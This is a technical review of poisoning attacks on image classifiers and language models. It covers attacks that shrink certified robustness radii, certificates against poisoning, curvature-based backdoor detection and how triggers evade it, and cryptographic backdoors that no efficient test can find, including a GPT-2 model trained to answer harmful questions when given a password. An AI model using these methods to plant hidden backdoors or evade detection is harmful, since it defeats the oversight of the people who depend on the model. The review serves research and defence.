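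$$\frac{d\tilde R}{du}=-\nabla^2_{u\theta}L_{\text{robust}}\,\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}L_{\text{robust}}\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\tilde R$$

The last factor is the effect of the weights on the average radius. The other two describe how the minimum moves when the pictures change. The middle factor is the inverse of the weight Hessian, which is far too large to compute, so Mehra and colleagues solve the corresponding linear equations approximately. The picture stage in deferred poisoning has no such term because it treats the weights as fixed. The formula requires the weight Hessian to be invertible, but a neural network's may not be. Training can also end at many different minima, so the attacker restarts the surrogate from new weights at intervals to keep the poison from depending on a single minimum.

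Mehra and colleagues also solve a case with one feature and a linear classifier. Suppose the target class averages 0.2, the other class averages 0.8, and training with squared loss puts the boundary halfway between them, at 0.5. For a linear classifier, the certified radius is the distance to the boundary, so a typical picture of either class has a radius of 0.3. With ε = 0.1, the best poison moves every training picture of the target class away from the other class, to an average of 0.1. This makes the classes look better separated in the training data, but the boundary moves to 0.45, and the radius of a clean target picture at 0.2 falls to 0.25. The radius of a typical picture in the other class rises to 0.35, so the average radius over both classes doesn't change.

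### The effect on trained networks

In the main experiments, the attack altered every training picture of the digit 8 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or every ship in CIFAR-10, about a tenth of the training data in each case. It could change each pixel value by at most 0.1 in MNIST and 0.03 (about 8/255) in CIFAR-10. The table shows results on clean test pictures of the target class, averaged over five training runs. Accuracy is the share of these pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius above zero.

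| Dataset and noise | Training method | Average certified radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | Gaussian augmentation | 0.521 → 0.059 | 85.8% → 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | MACER | 0.593 → 0.379 | 83.8% → 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 0.504 → 0.271 | 78.8% → 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | Gaussian augmentation | 0.634 → 0.221 | 75.0% → 42.3% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | MACER | 0.759 → 0.521 | 72.9% → 65.2% |
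| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 0.479 → 0.277 | 65.8% → 49.1% |
| MNIST, σ = 0.5 | Gaussian augmentation | 1.481 → 0.733 | 99.2% → 90.7% |
| MNIST, σ = 0.5 | MACER | 1.484 → 0.685 | 98.6% → 84.4% |
| MNIST, σ = 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 1.408 → 1.037 | 99.2% → 93.8% |

Across all fifteen combinations Mehra and colleagues tested, the average radius fell by 25% to 89%. Part of the fall comes from newly misclassified pictures, whose radius counts as zero. But the poison also shrank the radii of pictures that the network still classified correctly. In the first row, the average radius for correctly classified ships, calculated by dividing the overall average by the accuracy, fell from 0.61 to 0.22.

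This attack lowers accuracy. An engineer who checked each class separately would probably notice any of the losses in the table, but the smaller ones might not show in overall accuracy, as in Fowl and colleagues' face-recognition experiment. Mehra and colleagues report results only for the target class, so the effect on the other nine classes is unknown.

As a control, which the deferred poisoning paper lacks, they faintly blended pictures of other classes into the target pictures, within the same budget. In the setting of the first row, this lowered the average radius only to 0.470, so the damage came from the poison's design, not from tampering alone.

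A smaller certified radius does not prove that a model has become easier to fool, because the true distance to an error can be larger than the certified one. Mehra and colleagues therefore attacked the smoothed classifiers with PGD. For ships at σ = 0.25, the average change needed to fool the classifier fell from 1.754 to 0.132. Pictures the poisoned network already misclassified may account for part of that fall, but the result supports their explanation that the boundary moved closer to the clean pictures.

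The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's training method. Poison made for any of the three methods reduced the radii of networks trained with the other two, and poison made for Gaussian augmentation worked especially well. Poison made with a ResNet-20 also worked on the deeper ResNet-56 and ResNet-110. Penalising large weights gave little protection. On MNIST with Gaussian augmentation, a strong penalty reduced the average radius from 1.48 to 0.85 even without poison, close to the 0.73 measured with poison and no penalty.

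A smaller attack aimed to reduce the certified radius of one chosen test picture. The poisoner altered 500 bird pictures, 1% of CIFAR-10's training data, changing each pixel value by at most 0.06. Over five such targets, the average certified radius fell from 0.63 to 0.26. Like Zhang and colleagues' targeted attack, this one would not show up in averages over the whole test set.

All these figures date from 2020 and come from small networks. The CIFAR-10 network was only about 85% accurate without noise, and Mehra and colleagues did not attempt ImageNet because of the computation required. The results are evidence that the attack is possible, but not of how it would affect a current model.

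### A true certificate for a worse model

Poisoning the training data reduces how much the procedure can certify, but it doesn't invalidate the guarantees the procedure gives. Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it also holds for one trained on poisoned data. If the procedure certifies a radius of 0.2 for a poisoned network, no change shorter than 0.2 alters that network's answer, subject to the same 0.1% chance of error. Mehra and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they conclude that poisoning makes certified guarantees "meaningless".

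A defender who computes radii will thus get correct numbers but may not recognise them as bad. With MACER at σ = 0.5, the poisoned network's average radius for ships was 0.521. The clean network trained with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.25 had the same average, and the clean SmoothAdv network at σ = 0.5 had a lower one, 0.479. A defender would notice the damage only if they expected about 0.76, for instance from a clean reference model. Averaging the radius over all ten classes could hide most of the damage.

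A fixed requirement also lets the defender judge a model without knowing whether it was poisoned. If an application needs a certified radius of at least 0.5 for each picture, the defender can count how many pictures reach it and reject the model if too few do. He and colleagues tried smoothing as a defence against deferred poisoning but measured only ρ̂, so it is unknown whether the attack shrinks certified radii.

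A large certified radius does not show that a prediction is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate gives a distance within which the predicted class cannot change, whether that class is right or wrong. Their example is a classifier that gives the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. With σ = 0.25, the formula gives a certified radius of 0.17 everywhere, although the classifier is useless. A poisoned network's mistakes can also have valid certificates. Cullen and colleagues warn that users may take a certificate as evidence of security and neglect other protections.

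### Certificates that cover the training data

Smoothing takes the trained network as given. A more ambitious certificate covers every network that the victim could have ended up with if someone had tampered with the data within stated limits. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, define it for a test picture $x$ with label $y$ as

$$f_\theta(x')=y\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta\text{ and all }\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon'$$

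The set $\Theta$ contains the weights that training could produce from any dataset whose values all lie within ε of those in the given dataset. If the condition holds, no poison within ε can have created an adversarial example within ε′ of $x$. This rules out the harm that deferred poisoning and stability attacks aim for. The defender doesn't need the clean data, because if the given dataset is poisoned within ε, $\Theta$ also covers training on the clean original.

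FullCert replaces every pixel value and weight with an interval and trains entirely on these intervals. Each update subtracts one interval from another, which adds their widths, so the intervals can only grow. This keeps the certified budgets tiny. For telling handwritten 1s from 7s, Lorenz and colleagues set both ε and ε′ to 0.0001 and certified 60% of test pictures when training from scratch. On a scale from 0 to 1, that budget is about a fortieth of one brightness level and nearly 120 times smaller than the 3/255 used in deferred poisoning.

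*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to attackers who change only a few examples but by any amount, and obtains tighter bounds with mixed-integer programming, an optimisation technique. Its method never certifies a prediction wrongly but can fail to certify a safe one. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims to present the first general method for standard training that avoids such failures. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) deals with attacks that alter labels, which the clean-label attacks on robustness do not do.

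Another approach applies smoothing to the dataset itself. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, draw a small random sample of $k$ training pictures, add noise to them and to the test picture, train a network and record its answer. They repeat this with new samples and let the networks vote. Suppose the attacker has altered $m$ of the $n$ training pictures by a Euclidean length of at most $\epsilon_f$ each, and the test picture by at most $\epsilon_{te}$. No class's share of the vote can then change by more than

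$$\tau=\sum_{s=0}^{k}P(s)\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_f^2 s+\epsilon_{te}^2}}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right]$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability that a sample contains $s$ altered pictures. The answer is safe if the winner leads by more than 2τ, though Rose and Oprea also derive less demanding conditions.

For example, suppose each sample has 50 pictures, 1% of the training data is altered, $\epsilon_f=0.5$, σ = 0.35 and the test picture is unaltered. Then τ is about 0.22, so the winner needs a lead of 45 percentage points. If the alterations could be any size, τ would be 0.39 and the required lead 79 points. If the attacker alters every picture, all 50 pictures in each sample are poisoned, so τ is almost 1 and the method can certify nothing.

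For handwritten 1s and 7s, Rose and Oprea certified more than 45% of test pictures against an attacker who can alter 2% of the training data as well as the test pictures, with changes of length up to 1. RAB, an earlier method that adds noise without sampling, certified almost nothing when the attacker could alter more than 0.5% of the training data. But the advantage of limiting the size of the changes fades quickly as the limit rises. On the full set of digits, a limit of 2 gave almost the same result as no limit.

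These certificates don't yet cover the attacks on robustness. Mehra and colleagues' poison for MNIST alters a tenth of the data and can change each image by up to 2.8 in L2 norm, while full deferred poisoning alters all of the data. The certificates also take a lot of computation, since Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

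## Backdoors that leave no trace in the curvature

A defender who cannot prove that a model is safe can still look for signs of tampering, and Granziol and Flynn suggest looking in the input Hessian. A backdoored model reacts strongly to one particular change in the image, so the loss should curve sharply in the direction of that change. This works well for linear models. In deep networks, a backdoor can work before it is detectable in the Hessian, and Granziol later explained mathematically why this can happen.

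### The trigger as an eigenvector

Let δ be the change that the trigger makes to a picture, and let ΔL be the rise in loss that it causes. If the gradient at the clean picture is close to zero, the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion has to account for the whole rise. If δ also lies along an eigenvector of the Hessian, its eigenvalue must be

$$\lambda=\frac{2\,\Delta L}{\|\delta\|^2}$$

A trigger that changes four pixel values by 1 each and raises the loss by 5 needs an eigenvalue of 2.5. A faint trigger that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 needs an eigenvalue of only 0.33 to raise the loss by the same amount. Compact triggers should therefore be easier to find than faint ones that cover the whole picture.

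For linear regression, which predicts β·x, the input Hessian is ββᵀ at every input. Its only nonzero eigenvalue has an eigenvector along the weights β. Granziol and Flynn prove that β leans towards the trigger, and more strongly when the attacker poisons more examples. Their proof uses random inputs with unrelated labels, which is an easy case for the detector because the trigger is the only pattern in the data.

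They then trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits, adding a tiny cross to 10% of the pictures of other digits and relabelling them as 0. Test accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.24% to 87.75%. The trigger worked on 79.8% of the pictures that both the clean and the poisoned model classified correctly. The cross was clearly visible in the poisoned model's top eigenvector, and the second eigenvector looked like the clean model's first. Removing the poisoned part of the top eigenvector from incoming pictures disabled the backdoor and did little harm to clean ones.

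### A weaker signal in deep networks

The signal was less reliable in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. As Granziol and Flynn lowered the share of poisoned images, the top eigenvector stopped resembling the trigger well before the backdoor stopped working. At one learning rate, the attack succeeded 77% of the time with 0.1% of the data poisoned and 90% of the time with 0.3%. On ImageNet, the eigenvector showed the trigger even less precisely.

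They also trained GPT-2, a small language model, to answer harmful questions when the prompt contained a password. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first piece of the password ranked 37,823rd among the tokens in the clean model's leading eigenvector and 63rd in the poisoned model's. The other pieces ranked between 57th and 97th. That narrows the search greatly, but the highest-ranked token had about 41 times the weight of the password's first piece, and a defender who did not know the password would have no obvious reason to pick out that piece.

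One possible reason for the weaker signal is that a deep network's Hessian, unlike that of linear regression, varies with the input. A ReLU unit may activate only when the trigger is present. Such a unit outputs zero around clean pictures, so it contributes nothing to the Hessian there, however much it affects the network's output on triggered pictures.

Evidence from the weight Hessian is mixed. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) argues that backdoored models have a less smooth loss than benign ones. *CLIBE* (2024), however, compared ten backdoored text models with ten benign ones after changing their weights slightly, and found much smaller eigenvalues in the backdoored models. Curvature also depends on how the attacker installs the backdoor. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), models with backdoors written directly into the weights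 had top eigenvalues up to 77 times smaller than models backdoored by poisoning.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for recovering triggers on about 800 backdoored language models. No method reliably found every backdoor. A simple search over about 24,000 random tokens recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the trigger among the candidates. Analyzing the models' weights helped them separate real triggers from other strings that make a model misbehave.

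### The spike law

Granziol's 2026 paper studies the problem in kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts a value for a new input by comparing it with every training example. A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures how similar two inputs are. In the version used here, it equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities:

$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad a=(K+cI)^{-1}y$$

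The matrix $K$ holds the similarities between training examples, $y$ holds their labels, and a larger constant $c$ makes the model fit the labels less closely.

The attacker adds $m$ nearly identical examples at a point ζ, all with the wrong label $y_t$. Let $x_0$ be an input that carries the trigger and $k_0$ its similarity to ζ. The poison changes the prediction at $x_0$ by

$$\Delta f=k_0\,y_t\,\frac{m}{c+m}$$

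With $c=10$, one poisoned example gives 9% of the largest possible effect, ten give 50% and ninety give 90%.

The poison also makes the prediction slope more steeply at $x_0$, and this adds one large eigenvalue to the input Hessian. Granziol calls it a spike. Its size is

$$\Lambda=R\,(\Delta f)^2,\qquad R=\frac{\|\nabla_x k(x_0,\zeta)\|^2}{k_0^2}$$

A backdoor with half the effect therefore has a quarter of the spike. The factor $R$ depends on the kernel and on how far the triggered input lies from the poisoned examples. For the kernel that Granziol calls exponential, more often called Gaussian,

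$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),\qquad R=\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}$$

where $r$ is the distance between $x_0$ and ζ, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance.

With ℓ = 1, the factor is 1 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, so for the same effect on the prediction, the spike is a hundred times smaller at the shorter distance. If the attacker instead keeps the number of poisoned examples fixed, moving them from a distance of 1 to 0.1 raises the backdoor's effect by 64% but still makes the spike 37 times smaller.

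Granziol calls the case where $r$ is much smaller than ℓ the near-clone regime, because the triggered input is almost a copy of the poisoned examples. The poison raises the prediction most near ζ, but the prediction is almost flat there, so its slope is too small to produce the spike.

Whether a defender can see the spike depends on how much curvature the model has without any poison. Suppose this background curvature is 0.1. At a distance of 1, the spike rises above it once the poison has changed the prediction by 0.32. At a distance of 0.1, the poison would have to change the prediction by 3.2. If the labels are 0 and 1, the poison can't change the prediction by more than 1, so the spike stays below the background however many examples the attacker adds. Granziol calls this range the "twilight zone". It doesn't arise with a linear kernel, for which $R$ does not shrink in this way.

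### What the law leaves out

The derivation assumes that the poisoned examples form a tight cluster and that they account for nearly all of the change in both the prediction and its slope at the trigger. It also drops part of the Hessian. For squared loss, the full matrix is

$$H=\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top}+(f-y)\,\nabla^2 f$$

and the spike law describes only the first term. The second is zero if the defender computes the loss with the label that the attacker wants, because the model predicts that label and $f-y$ vanishes. A defender who uses the correct label gets a different result. Suppose the correct label is 0, the poisoned model predicts 1 and the whole prediction comes from the poison. With ℓ = 1, the second term then gives a curvature of about −1 in every direction near the summit of the hill.

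That is as large as the spike at a distance of 1, but negative. A test for a large positive eigenvalue would miss it, and no eigenvector would single out the trigger, because the curvature is nearly the same in all directions. A test of absolute curvature at the triggered input could still detect it. Granziol's claim that the attack is "provably spectrally undetectable" is therefore too strong even within the kernel model.

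The law also applies only at a single point, and the slope can be zero there but steep nearby. If adding a trigger of length $t$ changes the prediction by Δ, the slope must reach at least Δ/$t$ somewhere between the clean and the triggered image. The defender has to find that place without knowing the trigger, which is difficult.

### Near-clones inside a network

Two pictures with the same trigger can differ in nearly every pixel, but Granziol argues that they become near-clones in the features that a network computes just before its last layer. The argument relies on neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. When a network trains until it makes almost no errors on its training data, the features of each class gather around a common mean. Poisoned pictures carry the target class's label, so training should pull their features towards that class as well.

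Granziol checked this on a CIFAR-10 network trained with 1% poison. For each of the nine other classes, the average features of clean pictures were 5.1 to 6.2 away from the target class's mean. Adding the trigger reduced these distances to 1.1 to 1.8. The triggered pictures of each class were also more tightly grouped than the clean ones.

These measurements show that the trigger moves pictures of every class into one small region near the target class. They don't establish that the spike disappears. The near-clone condition compares distances with ℓ, and Granziol does not estimate ℓ for the network. When the kernel compares features, the spike also depends on how fast the features change with the pixels:

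$$\Lambda=\frac{(\Delta f)^2}{\ell^4}\,\big\|J_\phi(x_0)^{\top}\big(\phi(x_0)-\phi(\zeta)\big)\big\|^2$$

Here φ computes the features and $J_\phi$ is the matrix of their derivatives. If small changes to the pixels move the features a long way, the spike can be large even when the features lie close together.

### The backdoor works before it shows

In the main experiments, Granziol trained 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a small L-shaped trigger. He averaged the input Hessian over a dataset and measured how closely its top eigenvector matched the trigger. On both datasets, the attack succeeded with a smaller share of poisoned data than it took for the trigger to show up in the eigenvector.

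This delay agrees with the theory but doesn't confirm the near-clone explanation, because hidden units that stay inactive on clean pictures could also cause it. Also, the theory concerns the Hessian at the trigger, while the experiments average the Hessian over many pictures.

In one version of the attack, the poison share understates how many pictures ever carry the trigger, because the code randomly chooses whether to add it each time it loads a picture. At a share of 1%, about 60% of the pictures outside the target class would carry the trigger at least once in 90 passes through the data. This version requires access to the training pipeline. In the other version, the same pictures stay poisoned throughout training, as in a tampered dataset. That attack was slightly weaker, but the results were otherwise similar.

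With fixed poison, the trigger was not always in the first eigenvector. The table shows which eigenvector Granziol found to match the trigger most closely in the CIFAR-10 networks, with an overlap of 1 meaning a perfect match. The penalty is the defence described below.

| Penalty strength | Share poisoned | Eigenvector closest to the trigger | Overlap |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | 1% | First | 0.50 |
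| 0 | 2% | Second | 0.38 |
| 0 | 3% | First | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | Third | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | Second | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 1% | Second | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 2% | First | 0.95 |

A defender who looked only at the first eigenvector would have missed the best match in four of these seven networks. Computing the overlap also requires knowing the trigger. Without it, the defender has to search images of the eigenvectors for something suspicious, such as an L in one corner. Random cropping and flipping during training make this harder, because the L may appear in a different place.

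Triggers that are hard to see are not necessarily harder to detect this way. When Granziol used a slight warping of the whole image as the trigger, the top eigenvector showed a grid pattern even with only 0.1% of the data poisoned. He describes the comparison with the L-shaped trigger as anecdotal.

### Penalising the slope

Granziol's defence, input-gradient regularisation, adds a penalty to the training loss:

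$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L+\frac{\kappa}{2}\|\nabla_x L\|^2\Big]$$

The constant κ sets the strength of the penalty, which discourages steep rises in the loss as the pixels change, whereas CURE penalises changes in the slope. Penalising steep rises is closely related to adversarial training, which also favours small gradients because they limit how much a small change to the pixels can raise the loss.

The penalty suppresses both the poison and things the network needs to learn. Granziol proves that, in the kernel model, a larger κ always worsens the fit to the training data, including unusual but correctly labelled examples.

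Granziol's explanation of how the defence affects near-clones is less convincing. With a Gaussian kernel, the penalty acts like an increase in the length scale ℓ. This makes the near-clone condition easier to satisfy, since it requires $r$ to be small compared with ℓ, but Granziol concludes that it becomes harder. Doubling ℓ with $r$ fixed makes the factor $r^2/\ell^4$ 16 times smaller, so by this formula the penalty should hide whatever remains of a backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 networks in the table above, the trigger instead became easier to see, which suggests that the kernel model leaves out something important about how the penalty affects real networks.

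Another theorem states that the penalty shrinks the model's sensitivity exponentially during training, fastest in the directions that the poison uses. The proof accounts for the penalty's effect on the weights but not the effect of the ordinary loss, which favors fitting the poisoned labels and can counteract this shrinkage.

### Are the defended networks immune?

Granziol writes that the penalty and data augmentation together produce "the first known neural networks which are immune to data poisoning". The table gives his results with augmentation and 2% poison. He doesn't name the dataset, but the accuracies suggest CIFAR-10.

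| Penalty strength | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

After 90 epochs (passes through the training data) with the strongest penalty, the attack almost always failed, but the network also misclassified a quarter of clean pictures. After 450 epochs with the same penalty and the same share of poison, accuracy had risen by 3.9 points and the attack succeeded 70.7% of the time. The penalty had therefore only delayed the backdoor, and with further training the network learned it along with the rest of the task.

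Granziol also concludes that longer training improves the trade-off between accuracy and safety, but it does not at the strongest penalty. There, the network trained for 450 epochs had almost the same accuracy and attack success as the one trained for 90 epochs with a penalty of 30,000. Longer training helped slightly elsewhere in the table. The longer-trained network with a penalty of 30,000 was 1.4 points more accurate than the shorter-trained one with 10,000, but neither is safe to use, since attack success was 82% for both.

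The table has no network trained without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty lowers accuracy in total. Granziol and Flynn's unpenalised CIFAR-10 networks, also 110 layers deep, reached about 89% at similar poison shares. If the training was otherwise comparable, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by roughly 14 points after 90 epochs.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) had already reported a similar result. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, adversarial training reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%, with a test error of only 3%. The network's error on its training data was 7%, compared with 1% after ordinary training, which suggests that it had not learned most of the poisoned examples.

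Adversarial training does not work against every backdoor. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that its effect depends on how the training images are changed. Training with spatial changes, which move parts of a picture instead of altering pixel values directly, gave notable protection against triggers that cover a small patch. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites several studies in which models made robust to some adversarial attacks became more vulnerable to backdoors.

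### Would curvature reveal deferred poisoning?

A backdoor can evade a curvature test because it only has to affect pictures that carry the trigger. Deferred poisoning has no trigger, so it must make the model fragile around clean pictures, where the defender can measure that fragility. If the attack works by raising curvature, as He and colleagues claim, a test of the input Hessian should be able to detect it.

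Nobody appears to have published such a test by October 2026. The experiments in both Granziol papers use only backdoors with wrong labels.

The backdoor test would also need to change, because it averages the Hessian over many pictures and looks for a shared direction. Deferred poisoning computes a separate change for each picture, and the model may be fragile in a different direction around each one. Suppose the loss at every CIFAR-10 picture has one strongly curved direction, with an eigenvalue of 100. If all pictures share that direction, the averaged Hessian also has a top eigenvalue of 100. If the directions are spread evenly over all 3,072 dimensions, the top eigenvalue falls to about 0.03. The trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, is 100 in both cases. The trace, or the top eigenvalue at each picture, would therefore be a better measure.

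The defender would still need to know what level of input curvature is normal, because batch size and the model's confidence also affect it. They would also need to measure the gradient, since deferred poisoning might make the loss steeper without increasing its curvature. A direct test would be to train several networks on clean pictures and several on poisoned ones, then check whether the differences between the two groups exceed the variation within each.

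## When the party that trains the model is the attacker

An attacker who trains the model can sometimes hide a backdoor even from tests that are better than a curvature test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, provided that certain standard problems in cryptography are hard.

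In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on its own held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants. The conference paper by He and colleagues places deferred poisoning in a similar setting.

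### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor by comparison with an honest training procedure, which returns a classifier $h$ with the answers +1 and −1. The dishonest procedure returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a key. With the key, its holder can turn an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ for which $\tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x)$. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient algorithm $A$ that examines a model and outputs 0 or 1 satisfies

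$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big|\le\mathrm{negl}(n)$$

The security parameter $n$ sets, among other things, the length of the keys. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of $n$, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c > 0$. The definition describes what happens as $n$ grows, so it gives no probability of detection for a particular network.

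In the black-box version of undetectability, the tester $A$ can only choose inputs and observe the model's answers. In the white-box version, $A$ also sees the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that white-box undetectability is strictly stronger, because a tester with the weights can also run any query.

### A backdoor made from digital signatures

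A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier $h$. The check treats one part of the input as a message $w$, one bit as the desired answer $y$ and another part as a signature σ:

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y&\text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature of }(w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

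Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the model gives the same answers as $h$. The key holder writes the desired answer and a matching signature into the input. With a 512-bit signature, this changes at most 513 bits.

The construction works for any classifier, including one trained to be robust. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Finding an input on which $h$ and $\tilde h$ differ requires forging a signature, so even a tester who has the weights can't do it efficiently. But that tester might notice the signature check, so the backdoor is guaranteed to be undetectable only to testers who can query the model but not see its weights. Outsiders who see some backdoored inputs still can't make new ones, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

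*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) tested this kind of backdoor on image classifiers and found it effective, but processing the signatures required a lot of computation.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rebuild any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged, which prevents a client from erasing the backdoor by training the model further. The rebuilt network contains three copies of the original and outputs their majority vote. A small change to any one weight can affect at most one copy, so the vote stays the same and the gradient is zero. But a client who saw that further training changed nothing would have good reason to be suspicious.

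### A backdoor hidden in the random numbers

The white-box construction applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a small network:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ from a Gaussian distribution and the offsets $b_i$ at random, then trains the weights $w_i$. The dishonest trainer first picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot s$ lies very close to a half-integer, such as 2.5 or −0.5. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts the argument of every cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π, which reverses its sign:

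$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot(x+s)+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

The whole sum changes sign, and so does the answer, unless the sum was already very close to zero.

The vectors $g_i$ lie in thin layers evenly spaced along the direction of $s$, but a tester who doesn't know $s$ can't efficiently distinguish them from ordinary Gaussian vectors. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers. Cryptographers rely on the same assumption for encryption meant to withstand quantum attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. That version assumes that it is hard to find a hidden, fully connected group of nodes in a random graph.

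The dishonest trainer uses the client's data and follows the training algorithm exactly, tampering only with the random numbers. A client who verified every other step would still receive a backdoored model. But the key $s$ is easy to steal because it is the same for every input. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get $s$.

### Why a robust-looking model may not be robust

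An efficient robustness test that accepts 99% of honestly trained robust models must also accept almost 99% of their backdoored copies, even though the key holder can change those copies' output on any input. If the test accepted only half of the backdoored copies, its results would help distinguish the two groups, which contradicts undetectability.

With the signature construction, this applies to every test that only queries the model, regardless of the honest training procedure. PGD and similar attacks also use the weights, but they can't efficiently find the key holder's adversarial examples, because that would require forging a signature. With random Fourier features, the argument applies to anything a tester can efficiently compute from the weights, including the input Hessian.

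No valid certificate can show that a backdoored network is robust to changes as large as those the key holder makes. If the backdoor is undetectable to an efficient certification procedure, that procedure must also fail to certify nearly all honestly trained networks against changes of that size. Cohen and colleagues' certificates avoid this problem because they apply to the smoothed classifier, not the network as delivered.

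### How this differs from poisoned data

A dishonest trainer controls the weights and random numbers, while someone who poisons a dataset controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that data poisoning could produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing statistical defences would probably reveal it.

The white-box result also applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes. That paper extends the idea behind the ReLU version to image classifiers with many layers. An earlier extension used program obfuscation to hide backdoors in a wider range of networks, but the required obfuscation is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also adapts the approach to modern networks.

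Even in the random-feature model, the key may give its holder no special power. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that the backdoor needs much smaller changes than naturally occurring adversarial examples do. But Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key can efficiently do better than the key holder. The size of the key makes this plausible. A key that changes 100 input values has a Euclidean length of 20, while a random change of length 0.5 shifts a typical cosine by nearly half a turn. An adversary who can see the weights can probably find much shorter changes.

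Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor for deep networks that does give its holder such an advantage. The network's first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The trainer generates this matrix together with a secret vector that the matrix maps almost to zero, so adding the vector to an input barely changes the output. Even a tester with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than chance at telling the backdoored matrix from an honest one, and finding a similar vector without knowing the secret one is as hard as certain lattice problems. The backdoor therefore makes the model give nearly the same output for inputs that it should distinguish, which is the opposite of fragility.

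Deferred poisoning needs no key, so any attacker can exploit the model's fragility, and random noise can also cause errors. This exposes the model to more kinds of harm than a signature backdoor does, but it also makes the problem easier to find, because a client can add noise to validation pictures and count the errors. The same test would almost never reveal a signature backdoor, since random noise almost never produces a valid signature.

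### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client can try to make a backdoor useless without knowing whether there is one. For models that output a number between −1 and 1, Goldwasser and colleagues propose a version of randomised smoothing that averages the outputs for the noisy copies instead of taking a vote. They prove that, with noise of standard deviation σ, the averaged model $\bar h$ satisfies

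$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|$$

However maliciously the trainer built the original model, a small enough change to the input cannot move the averaged output far. But averaging can reduce accuracy. If the correct output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, averaging can add up to $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ to the average error for inputs with $d$ values, under some conditions on the data. For 3,072 values and σ = 0.5, that is about $55L$, so the accuracy guarantee is useful only if the correct output varies very slowly. A trainer who knows σ can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

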